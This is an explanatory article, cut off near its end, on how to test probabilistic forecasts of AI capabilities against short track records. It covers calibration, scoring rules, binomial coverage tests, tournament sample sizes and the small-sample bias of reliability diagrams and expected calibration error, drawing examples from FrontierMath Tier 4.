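# Checking probabilistic forecasts of AI capabilities against short track records

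## What is being forecast, and what counts as one test of it?

A probabilistic forecast of AI capability is a statement about what AI systems will be able to do by some future date, with a probability that it will turn out true. Research organisations, expert panels and prediction markets publish such forecasts. Many concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems used to score a model, usually by the percentage it solves.

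One outcome rarely shows whether a probability was a good one. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, 70% may still have been right. Checking a forecaster therefore means collecting many stated probabilities and comparing them with what happened. Statisticians call agreement between the two calibration, or reliability, which here doesn't refer to how dependably an AI system works. For AI forecasts the collection is small, and its size is easy to overestimate because one year's evaluations can produce hundreds of results that all depend on the same development.

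### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest kind of forecast gives the probability that an AI will cross a threshold by a given date, so the outcome is either yes or no. In 2025, for example, a page on the prediction market Manifold, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, listed a 55% chance that, before 2028, an AI would score above 85% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI.

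Other forecasts concern the score itself. An interval forecast might give a 90% probability that the best score at the end of next year will be between 20% and 60%. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of how well language models forecast numbers, uses intervals because they make uncertainty explicit and are easier to elicit than a full distribution. A full distribution gives, for every possible score z, the probability F(z) that the result will be z or lower. The other forms of forecast can be calculated from it. For example, if a forecaster spreads probability evenly between 20% and 60%, the chance of a score above 50% is one in four, and the central 90% interval runs from 22% to 58%.

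A forecast can also fix the score and spread its probability over dates. An earlier copy of *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* listed a market on the year in which an AI would reach 95% on FrontierMath, with 2031 as the market's estimate. A belief about dates can be restated as one about scores, because the best score to date can't fall as long as the benchmark stays the same. For example, the chance of reaching 50% by the end of 2027 equals the chance that the best score on that day is at least 50%. But a forecast of dates can take longer to check, because until an AI reaches the threshold, we learn only that it didn't do so on the dates that have already passed.

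### Calibration, sharpness, coverage and scores

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) defines calibration to mean that among all cases given the same probability p, the event should happen in 100·p percent of them. If ten events are each forecast at 70% and seven happen, the forecasts match this definition exactly.

Sharpness is how narrow or decisive a forecast is. For example, an interval from 35% to 45% is sharper than one from 20% to 60%. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes sharpness as a feature of the forecast only, so it can be assessed before the result is known. Assessing calibration also requires the outcomes.

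Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. If nine of ten 90% intervals contain the result, coverage is 90%. A forecaster could reach that figure without knowing anything by answering "between 0% and 100%" nine times and giving an interval sure to miss the tenth time. The usual aim in the field is therefore to maximise sharpness subject to calibration, a principle that *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) takes from earlier work by Gneiting and colleagues.

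Scoring rules combine the two properties in one number. Let x be the stated probability and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better in each of these formulas:

- Brier score = (x − y)²
- Log score = −ln(x) if the event happens, −ln(1 − x) if it does not
- Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz, where y is now the observed score and 1[y ≤ z] equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise

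A forecast of 70% gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The log scores are 0.36 and 1.20. Both rules are proper, which means a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating her true belief. If she believes 70%, stating 70% gives her an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse.

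Dimitriadis and colleagues split the mean score over a record into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. If seven of ten events happen, the uncertainty term is 0.21, which is the score of someone who says 70% every time. Someone who says 90% every time adds a miscalibration of (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, for a total of 0.25. A forecaster who says 100% for the seven and 0% for the three tells the cases apart perfectly, so her discrimination is 0.21 and her score is zero.

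Proper scoring rules can still rank forecasters differently. Dimitriadis and colleagues analyse a solar flare forecasting contest in which the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better mean Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But the agency's mean log score was infinite, because the log score gives an unlimited penalty to any forecaster who assigns zero probability to an outcome that then occurs. This is awkward for a short record, since a single case can decide the whole ranking.

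The CRPS extends the Brier score to full distributions. At each threshold z, the term inside the integral is the Brier score for the event "the result is z or lower", and the integral adds these scores up. If the forecast is the even spread from 20% to 60% and the result is 50%, the thresholds below 50% contribute 5.63 and those above it 0.21, so the CRPS is about 5.8 percentage points. A forecast of exactly 40%, with no spread, would score 10, because the CRPS of a single-number forecast is its distance from the result. If the result were exactly 40%, the single-number forecast would score 0 and the even spread 3.3.

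### The levels at which results repeat

All these measures average over a record, and an average is hard to interpret without knowing what the entries have in common. Results in AI evaluation repeat at six levels. Here, a "task" is a benchmark or other test that yields one score and receives its own forecast, and an "item" is a single question within a task.

| Level | What changes from one repeat to the next | What stays the same |
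|---|---|---|
| Benchmark item | The question and its difficulty | The model and the date |
| Repeated run | Chance in the answers that the model generates | The model and the questions |
| Checkpoint or training seed | The stage of training at which developers save a copy, or the random values from which training starts | The model's design and its developer's methods |
| Task | The skill under test and the way of scoring it | The models available at the time |
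| Model | The developer, size, data and training method | The general state of the art |
| Evaluation round | The state of AI progress and the set of forecasts | At best, the forecaster's way of working |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise from data noise. Prediction noise is the variation in a model's answers to a fixed question, and averaging over reruns reduces it. Data noise comes from having drawn these questions rather than others of the same kind, and rerunning the same questions does not reduce it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model that solves half has a standard error of about 4 points. Data noise doesn't matter for a forecast of the score on one particular benchmark, but it does for a forecast of general mathematical ability, because the benchmark's questions are then only a sample, and often a small one.

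A model can get the same score on two runs while solving different problems. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice on the 48 private problems of Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems across the two.

Training also adds random variation to scores. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports an experiment with ten one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. The variation in scores over the last few checkpoints of a run closely tracked the noise from starting values (R² of 0.82) and from data order (0.86). A developer can therefore estimate much of the random variation from training using a single run. However, that estimate covers only one model design at one point in time, and forecasts of next year's capabilities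 mostly go wrong for other reasons.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% interval of 20% to 35% for the underlying score of next year's best model on 48 problems, and the model turns out to have a 40% chance of solving each one. The standard deviation of a single run's score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 48), or about 7 percentage points, so one run could easily score 33% and make the forecast look correct. Averaging a thousand runs reduces the standard error to 0.2 points, which establishes beyond reasonable doubt that the underlying score is about 40% and the interval missed it. But the thousand runs test only one forecast, because they all reflect the same misjudgement of a year's progress. Together they count as one failure, just as they would count as one success if the interval had extended to 45%.

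A simple model makes the point general. Write the forecast error in round r, on task t, in run k as

error = a(r) + b(r,t) + e(r,t,k)

where e is the luck of the run, b is a mistake about the particular task, and a is a mistake about AI progress as a whole. More runs average out e. More tasks average out b. But a(r) is the same number for every task in the round, and a new training method that lifts all scores at once goes straight into it. Only another round brings a new value of a. The intermediate levels fit the same scheme: extra seeds average out the luck of training, and extra models average out the peculiarities of each developer, while whatever the whole industry did that year remains.

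### A running example

Suppose that each January a forecaster states a 90% interval for the best score any model will have reached by December on each of 25 tasks. After four years she has published 100 intervals, and 90 of the outcomes have fallen inside them, so her actual coverage matches the 90% she stated.

How reassuring this result is depends on the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent outcomes the 100 intervals are worth. Running every model a thousand times on each task would have produced 100,000 scores, but still only 100 intervals and four rounds. The effective sample size depends on how strongly errors within a round are correlated. The total of 90 would be the same whether the misses came two or three to a year or all ten fell in one year, which would put that year's coverage at 15 out of 25, or 60%.

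### Why the records are short

Four rounds is a generous assumption. A forecast about the end of next year takes a year or more to resolve, however many tasks it covers. A question such as Manifold's on reaching 85% before 2028 can stay open for more than two years and then give only one yes-or-no result.

Benchmarks can also become saturated, which Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define as the top models scoring close to the ceiling, with differences no larger than statistical noise. They computed a saturation index for 60 language benchmarks and found it high or very high for 29. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five years. That difference was not statistically significant, though age and test set size were the two most consistent predictors of saturation in their joint analysis. The figure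 for young benchmarks is more troubling for forecasters because it suggests that many benchmarks stop separating the best models before a third yearly round could resolve.

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how fast this can happen. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems, each drawn from weeks of research. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), gives about 5% as the best score at the launch on 11 July 2025. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3% five days later, or three of the 48 private problems. The two figures differ by less than one problem. 量子位 also reports that Epoch AI's page of sample problems once suggested that some of them might resist AI for decades. That remark now looks wrong, but it can't count in anyone's track record because it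 gave no probability.

GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on FrontierMath Tier 4, with a standard error of 6 points (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems, or 31% (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*), and GPT-5.4 Pro then scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In June, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the problems and removed seven, which makes scores from before and after the revision hard to compare (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, change log). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% that month on the 43 problems that remained (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*).

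By September 2026, fourteen months after the tier's launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a score of 97.6%, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems in the new set. It also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. 量子位 reports that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

A forecaster who had started yearly rounds on the day of the launch would have resolved one of them. Her second round, in July 2026, would have opened with the best score near 90% and little left to predict. Quarterly rounds would have given her four resolved rounds, each testing a smaller step, but a wrong view of the pace of progress could have caused errors in several in a row. Epoch AI has since moved on to harder problems. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra has solved two of them. Forecasts about that benchmark start with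 no resolved rounds.

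## How many resolved forecasts does it take to detect overconfidence?

A forecaster is overconfident if her intervals are too narrow, or her probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, given what she knows. Suppose her 90% intervals contain the result only 70% of the time. If results follow a normal distribution around her central estimate, her intervals are 37% narrower than they should be, because they extend 1.04 standard deviations to each side instead of 1.64. A short record can easily fail to reveal even an error this large.

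We assume for now that outcomes are independent, so a miss on one forecast doesn't change the probability of a miss on another. This is an optimistic assumption for AI results from the same year.

### The binomial test of coverage

The simplest test counts misses. If true coverage is 90%, the probability of exactly k misses in n forecasts is

P(k) = C(n, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k forecasts miss. We find the smallest number of misses that a forecaster with 90% coverage would reach no more than 5% of the time, and reject her claim if she reaches it. The test is one-sided because it only looks for intervals that are too narrow. Its power is the probability that it catches a forecaster who really is overconfident.

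Over three forecasts, someone with 90% coverage has a 27% chance of at least one miss, so one miss can't be grounds for rejection. The chance of two or more misses is 2.8%, so the rule is to reject at two. A forecaster with 70% coverage reaches two misses with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%, so almost four in five such forecasters would pass.

| Outcomes | Reject if misses reach | Chance of rejection if true coverage is 90% | If it is 80% | If it is 70% |
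|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 10% | 22% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.3% | 12% | 35% |
| 20 | 5 | 4.3% | 37% | 76% |
| 50 | 10 | 2.5% | 56% | 96% |
| 100 | 16 | 4.0% | 87% | over 99.9% |

Detecting a true coverage of 70% with 80% power takes at least 25 outcomes. The forecaster in the running example would have that many after one year if her tasks were independent. Milder overconfidence is much harder to detect. If the true coverage is 80%, a test with 50 outcomes would detect the overconfidence only slightly more than half the time.

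An extra outcome can also make the test weaker. With four forecasts, the chance of two or more misses at 90% coverage is 5.2%, just over the limit, so the rule has to require three. Power against 70% coverage therefore falls from 22% with three forecasts to 8% with four. This happens because misses come in whole numbers. Small differences in power between short records therefore don't mean much.

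Intervals can also be too wide, which is even harder to detect from a short record. A forecaster with 90% coverage has a 5.2% chance of 28 hits in a row and a 4.7% chance of 29. Showing that coverage is above 90%, at the same 5% level, therefore takes at least 29 outcomes.

### What a clean record proves

If a forecaster's first three intervals all contain the result, that is only weak evidence that her coverage is 90% rather than 70%. The probability of this outcome is 0.9³ = 0.729 with 90% coverage and 0.7³ = 0.343 with 70%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.1. Someone who began by thinking the two coverage rates equally likely should now put about 68% on the higher one.

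Each further hit multiplies the ratio by 9/7, while each miss divides it by three, so one miss cancels more than four hits. Ten hits in ten favour 90% coverage over 70% by a factor of 12, and it takes 12 hits without a miss to pass a factor of 20. If all the outcomes were independent, the running example's 90 hits in 100 would favour 90% by more than 100,000 to one, which would put the conclusion beyond serious doubt. The strength of that conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of independence.

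A confidence interval considers every possible coverage value, rather than just two. The exact 95% (Clopper–Pearson) interval excludes a coverage value if, at that value, a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would occur less than 2.5% of the time. After n hits and no misses, for example, the lower end L solves Lⁿ = 0.025.

| Record | Observed coverage | Exact 95% confidence interval for true coverage |
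|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 29.2% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55.5% to 99.7% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68.3% to 98.8% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78.2% to 96.7% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82.4% to 95.1% |

Even if three outcomes out of three fall inside their forecast intervals, the forecaster's intervals could still miss more than half the time. Even 18 hits in 20 don't rule out a true coverage of 70%.

### Why rare events need more cases

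If 90% intervals have 70% coverage, the true miss rate is 30%, three times the stated 10%. Detecting that error with 80% power takes 25 forecasts. Detecting a threefold error takes 52 forecasts if the stated rate is 5% and the true rate is 15%, and about 260 if they are 1% and 3%. Lower rates require more forecasts because the test depends on the number of events, and rare events take longer to accumulate. In each case, the record would contain about two and a half events on average if the forecaster were calibrated, but between seven and eight at the true rate.

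A short record without any events can't rule out overconfidence either. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 20 events and none happens, the true rate could still be as high as 14% (the one-sided 95% upper limit). That limit falls below 5% only after 59 forecasts without an event, and below 1% only after 299.

Bank supervisors have dealt with this problem for decades. Each day a bank states a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days, and supervisors count the days it exceeds that loss, called exceptions, over about 250 trading days. *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, tabulates the test's error rates. If five exceptions are enough to reject a bank's model, the test wrongly rejects 10.8% of accurate models and accepts 43.9% of models whose stated loss is exceeded on 2% of days, twice as often as it should be. Raising the threshold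 to seven exceptions reduces false alarms to 1.4%, but the test then accepts 37.5% of models whose stated loss is exceeded on 3% of days.

No single threshold keeps both error rates low, so the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) uses three zones. Up to four exceptions in 250 outcomes raise little concern, ten or more almost certainly indicate a bad model, and for anything in between the supervisor should ask for more information before acting. The framework describes such tests as "limited in their power" but still prefers them to pure judgement. An explicit category for inconclusive results would suit AI forecasts too, but a forecaster with 25 independent outcomes a year would need ten years to collect the 250 that banks collect in one.

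### Comparing average scores

Scores allow a different kind of check, which is whether another forecast would have done better. Suppose that a forecaster says 90% for events that happen 70% of the time, and a rival says 70%. Her average Brier score is 0.25 against the rival's 0.21, as calculated earlier, a difference of 0.04. On a single question, she scores 0.08 lower than the rival if the event happens and 0.32 higher if it doesn't. The number of questions follows from these figures:

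- Standard deviation of the difference = (0.32 + 0.08) × √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.183
- Questions needed = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 0.183 / 0.04)² ≈ 130

The constant 1.645 sets a one-sided significance level of 5%, and 0.842 sets the power at 80%. A two-sided test uses 1.960 instead of 1.645 and needs about 165 questions.

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives the mean and variance of the difference in Brier score between a forecaster who says q and a rival who says q′, for an event with true probability p. The mean is (q − q′)(q + q′ − 2p) and the variance is 4p(1 − p)(q − q′)². If the rival is right, so that q′ = p, the mean is the square of the forecaster's error and the standard deviation is proportional to the error. Halving the error therefore quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. Comparing a forecaster who says 80% with a rival who correctly says 70% would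 take about 520 questions to reach 80% power.

The score comparison needs 130 outcomes and the binomial test only 25 because the two tests have different null hypotheses. The binomial test's null hypothesis is that 90% is correct. The score comparison's is that 90% and 70% score equally well, which is true when the event happens 80% of the time. The binomial test therefore has to distinguish 70% from 90%, while the score comparison has to distinguish 70% from 80%. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the required number of outcomes. Most of the remaining difference arises because yes-or-no outcomes vary more at a frequency of 80% than at 90%.

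For example, suppose the forecaster says 90% a hundred times and 80 of the events happen. A calibrated forecaster would see 20 or more failures only 0.2% of the time, so the binomial test firmly rejects 90%. But forecasting 70% every time would have given the same mean Brier score, 0.17. The record is therefore strong evidence of overconfidence, but the Brier score gives no reason to prefer the 70% forecasts.

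### How many questions tournaments need

Published analyses of forecasting tournaments give similar numbers. MacKay compares a forecaster whose probabilities are off by ten percentage points with one who knows the true probabilities. If the true probabilities are all 50%, the better forecaster gains an average of 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The worse forecaster therefore still has a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions and a 2% chance after 400. By the formula above, the better forecaster would need about 620 questions to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant lead.

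*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, simulates contests between a perfect forecaster and noisy ones. One noisy forecaster, who missed the true probability by 6.5 percentage points on average, beat the perfect forecaster in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. Even with 100 independent questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the better forecaster's lead was statistically significant less than half the time. A reader objected that a difference too small to detect after 100 questions might be too small to matter. The reply was that a consistent error of ten percentage points does matter, and standard tests struggle to detect even that. This seems right for AI forecasts, where someone might well act on a probability of 90% but not on one of 80%.

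In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculated how many forecasts they would need for their own benchmark, in which AI agents forecast events listed on the prediction market Polymarket. Detecting an advantage of 0.02 over the market's Brier score with 80% power takes about 350 resolved yes-or-no forecasts, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many. The comparison of 80% with 70% also has a mean advantage of 0.01 but needs only about 520 forecasts, mainly because the score difference between two forecasts ten points apart varies little from question to question. The sample size therefore depends on how far apart the forecasts are as well as on the advantage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of calculation for AI benchmarks before deciding how many questions to commission, and tournament organisers could do the same.

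Picking the best of many forecasters is harder than comparing two. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 100 questions. A contestant with a typical error of 10 points beat one with an error of 15 points 78% of the time. But when Aldous entered 300 contestants with errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won. The most accurate contestants make nearly identical forecasts, so their scores are nearly identical too. The less accurate ones differ from each other, and there are so many of them that some will, by luck, err toward the actual outcomes.

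Aldous assumes that contestants' errors are independent, which he calls unrealistic because people who read the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. The paradox also weakens when even the best contestants make sizeable errors. Large tournaments are still useful despite the paradox. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. This is a reasonable way to assemble a good group, which is much easier than identifying its best member.

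Real leaderboards show the same noise. During a 2024 tournament for AI forecasting systems, Metaculus found that the bot with the best results against its professional forecasters ranked only 40th against other bots. One reason was that the bot gave a 1% probability to an event that happened, on a question the professionals hadn't answered. The bot's average lead over the professionals had a 95% interval from −14 to 28 points. Metaculus counted the sample for that comparison as at most 47 questions after giving related ones less weight.

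### Three findings that are easy to confuse

"Not shown to be miscalibrated" means only that a test failed to reject calibration. With three outcomes, a forecaster whose 90% intervals have 70% coverage gets this result 78% of the time. Small records produce this result almost automatically, so it means little unless the test's power is reported with it.

Showing that a forecaster is calibrated within a margin is a much stronger finding than failing to detect miscalibration, and it requires reversing the test. The null hypothesis becomes that the forecaster is off by at least that margin, and only evidence of good calibration can reject it. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) proposes such tests for yes-or-no events, using confidence bands around the curve that relates stated probabilities to actual frequencies. *Calibration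 Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) describes an analogous test for a wider class of outcomes.

For interval coverage, suppose we want to show that a forecaster's true coverage is above 80%. With 13 outcomes or fewer, this is impossible at the 5% level, because a forecaster with 80% coverage would have more than a 5% chance of no misses. With 20 outcomes, passing the test requires no misses, and a forecaster with exactly 90% coverage achieves this 12% of the time. With 50 outcomes, she can miss up to five and passes 62% of the time. With 100, she can miss up to 13 and passes 88% of the time. The running example's ten misses in 100 would pass this test if the outcomes were independent. They wouldn't establish coverage above 85%, since a forecaster with 85% coverage would do at least as well about one time in ten. Because the choice of margin matters so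 much, it should be made before the results are known.

Scoring better than a rival doesn't establish that a forecaster is better calibrated. Suppose that half of all events have a true probability of 95% and the other half 45%. Someone who says 70% every time is perfectly calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A rival who says 99% for the likelier half and 40% for the rest is slightly overconfident in both groups, but she has a better expected score, 0.15, because she can tell the likelier events from the others.

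Failing to find a difference between two forecasters doesn't show that they are equally good. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared the combined forecasts of twelve language models with those of 925 people on 31 questions and found no statistically significant difference. But with 31 questions, a two-sided test has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about half a standard deviation. A separate, exploratory analysis found the two crowds equivalent within the bounds of a medium-sized effect, which by convention is also half a standard deviation. If score differences varied as much as in the 90%-against-70% example, that would be 0.09 on the Brier score, more than twice what a forecaster adds to their expected score by saying 90% when the true probability is 70%. The equivalence result is more informative than the failure to find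 a difference, but it still allows a difference that most users would care about.

Even two effects of nearly the same size can differ in statistical significance. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested whether deliberation between language models improved their forecasts on 202 questions. When different models shared the same information, the mean log score (lower is better) fell by 0.020, with a p-value of 0.017. When each model had only part of the information, it fell by 0.022, with a p-value of 0.182. The score changes varied about twice as much from question to question in the second case, so the smallest effect detectable with 80% power was 0.047 instead of 0.023. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that deliberation helps only when models share information.

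Readers easily make this kind of mistake. One commenter on *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* read that professionals beat the bots without statistical significance and concluded that "bots are getting almost as good as pros". In spring 2026 the bots came close. Metaculus reported an average score of −1.25 for its bot team over 99 questions, where zero means equal performance with the professionals, and a one-sided p-value of 0.247. Metaculus warned that this "should not be confused with a tie". The 95% interval, from −4.87 to 2.37, is more useful than the p-value because it limits how far behind the bots could plausibly be. The interval for the second quarter of 2025 was −28.63 to −11.41, so the gap had clearly narrowed by spring 2026, although 99 questions weren't enough to establish which team was better.

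## What can reliability diagrams show when outcomes are few?

Most forecasters state many different probabilities. A coverage test checks these one at a time, while a reliability diagram plots them all together, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. If the points rise less steeply than the diagonal, the forecaster looks overconfident, because events she thought unlikely happen more often than she predicted and events she thought likely happen less often. A steeper rise suggests underconfidence.

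### How the choice of bins changes the picture

The diagram is easy to draw if a forecaster uses only a few round numbers, such as 10%, 20% and 30%. If almost every forecast has its own probability, each observed frequency is either 0% or 100%, and the plot is useless. Analysts therefore group the forecasts:

1. Divide the range from 0% to 100% into bins.
2. Average the stated probabilities in each bin.
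3. Work out what share of the events in the bin happened.
4. Plot the share against the average.

Suppose a forecaster gives ten events probabilities of 5%, 15%, 30%, 35%, 45%, 55%, 65%, 70%, 85% and 95%, and the events at 30%, 55%, 65%, 85% and 95% happen. The table shows the reliability diagram's points for different numbers of equally wide bins.

| Bins | Average forecast → observed frequency | Impression |
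|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% → 20%, 74% → 80% | Slightly underconfident |
| 3 | 17% → 33%, 50% → 50%, 83% → 67% | Overconfident |
| 4 | 10% → 0%, 37% → 33%, 63% → 67%, 90% → 100% | Close to calibrated |
| 5 | 10% → 0%, 33% → 50%, 50% → 50%, 68% → 50%, 90% → 100% | No clear pattern |

The same ten forecasts look underconfident with two bins and overconfident with three. An analyst who tried several ways of binning them could pick whichever result she preferred.

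The choice of bins can also change the diagram for larger records. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins. Putting equal numbers of forecasts in each bin doesn't solve this, mainly because several identical forecasts can fall on the boundary between two bins.

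### Why a calibrated forecaster shows a calibration error

Many researchers reduce the diagram to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of forecasts:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |observed frequencyₖ − average forecastₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of forecasts in bin k and n is the total. In the example above, the ECE is 0.06 with two or four bins, 0.10 with three and 0.11 with five. With a single bin it is zero, because the average forecast and the overall frequency are both 50%.

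The ECE has an upward bias in small samples. Chance moves each observed frequency above or below the true one, and the formula counts both directions as error. The size of the bias is easy to work out for a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly over ten bins, at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. If a bin contains m forecasts at probability p, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m), and its average distance from p is about 0.8 times that. Averaging over the ten bins gives

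average ECE ≈ 0.32 / √m

A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 500 forecasts, 50 in each of ten bins, has an average expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.045. With 50 forecasts, five in each bin, the approximation gives an average ECE of 0.14 and an exact binomial calculation gives 0.145, so the same forecaster would appear to be off by about 15 percentage points on average.

With few forecasts, real miscalibration adds surprisingly little to the expected calibration error (ECE) that chance alone produces. Suppose events forecast below 50% happen ten percentage points more often than stated, and events forecast above 50% happen ten points less often. The true calibration error is then 0.10, but with 50 forecasts the average ECE is 0.18, compared with 0.145 for a calibrated forecaster. A published ECE of 0.15 on 50 forecasts is therefore almost no evidence about whether the forecaster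 is calibrated.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same bias in simulations of image classifiers. With 200 cases and 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated model regularly appeared to have a large calibration error. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which are the ones a test should clear.

Using fewer bins reduces the noise but lets errors within a bin cancel out, as the single-bin example shows. According to Roelofs and colleagues, the best number of bins grows with the sample size. It also depends on the true calibration curve, which the analyst is trying to estimate. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived upper bounds on the bias and found the number of bins that minimises it.

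Other estimators try to remove the bias. One estimates the bias in each bin and subtracts it. Another, from Roelofs and colleagues, puts equal numbers of forecasts in each bin and uses as many bins as possible while the observed frequencies still rise from bin to bin. They found that the first works better for perfectly calibrated models and the second for miscalibrated ones. *V-ECE* (2026) instead learns a correction to the forecasts from some of the data and measures how much it improves the score on the rest. A poor correction can only lower the estimate, so the method tends to understate miscalibration. It also needs separate data for the second step, and a forecaster with 20 outcomes has few to set aside.

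### Consistency bands and confidence bands

A better response to noise is to show how much of it to expect. *Increasing the reliability of reliability diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2007) introduced a way to do this with any choice of bins. The analyst assumes that every stated probability is correct, simulates each outcome at random using that probability, and redraws the diagram. After many repetitions, the middle 90% of simulated frequencies at each point forms a 90% consistency band around the diagonal. A point outside the band would be unusual for a calibrated forecaster.

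If all the forecasts are at 70%, the binomial distribution gives the 90% band without simulation. The band runs from 40% to 100% with five outcomes, from 55% to 85% with 20, and from 62% to 77% with 100. With five outcomes, it contains 97% of results rather than 90% because the observed frequency can only move in steps of 20 percentage points.

A confidence band instead surrounds the observed frequencies and shows which true frequencies are compatible with them. Suppose 11 of 20 events forecast at 70% happen. The observed frequency of 55% is just inside the consistency band, so the result doesn't count against the forecaster. But the exact 90% confidence interval runs from 35% to 74%, so the true frequency could be 70%, but it could also be as low as 35%. The consistency band is useful for testing calibration, but passing that test doesn't prove the forecasts are calibrated, and the confidence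 band makes this much easier to see. R-universe's *Reliability Diagrams Using Isotonic Regression*, the manual for a software package that draws these diagrams, documents both, so readers of a published diagram should check which band it shows.

These bands usually apply to one point at a time. If each of ten independent points has a 10% chance of falling outside its band, a calibrated forecaster has a 65% chance of at least one point falling outside. Standard bands also assume independent outcomes. When outcomes are correlated, the simulation has to redraw related outcomes in blocks, which usually makes the bands wider.

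### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan's method, CORP, uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm to choose the bins, so the analyst doesn't have to. Its one assumption is that events with higher stated probabilities happen at least as often as events with lower ones.

The ten forecasts from earlier show how it works. In order of stated probability, with 1 for an event that happened, the outcomes are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Each outcome starts as its own bin. Whenever a bin has a higher frequency than the next one, the algorithm merges the two and averages them:

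- The event at 30% happened and the one at 35% did not, so the two merge into a bin with a frequency of 1/2. The event at 45% didn't happen either, so it joins them and the frequency falls to 1/3.
- The event at 65% happened and the one at 70% did not, so these also merge at 1/2. That is lower than the 1 at 55%, so all three merge at 2/3.
- No violations remain. The two lowest forecasts have a frequency of 0 and the two highest have a frequency of 1.

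The recalibrated probabilities are therefore 0 for the first two forecasts, 1/3 for the next three, 2/3 for the next three and 1 for the last two. No other non-decreasing values would give a better Brier score on these outcomes. The result happens to match the diagram with four equal bins, but the analyst didn't have to choose the bins.

CORP also provides a way to calculate the split of the average score introduced earlier, into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. For the Brier score, the calculation needs three averages:

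- The original forecasts score 0.168.
- The recalibrated probabilities score 0.133.
- A constant forecast of 50%, the overall frequency, scores 0.250.

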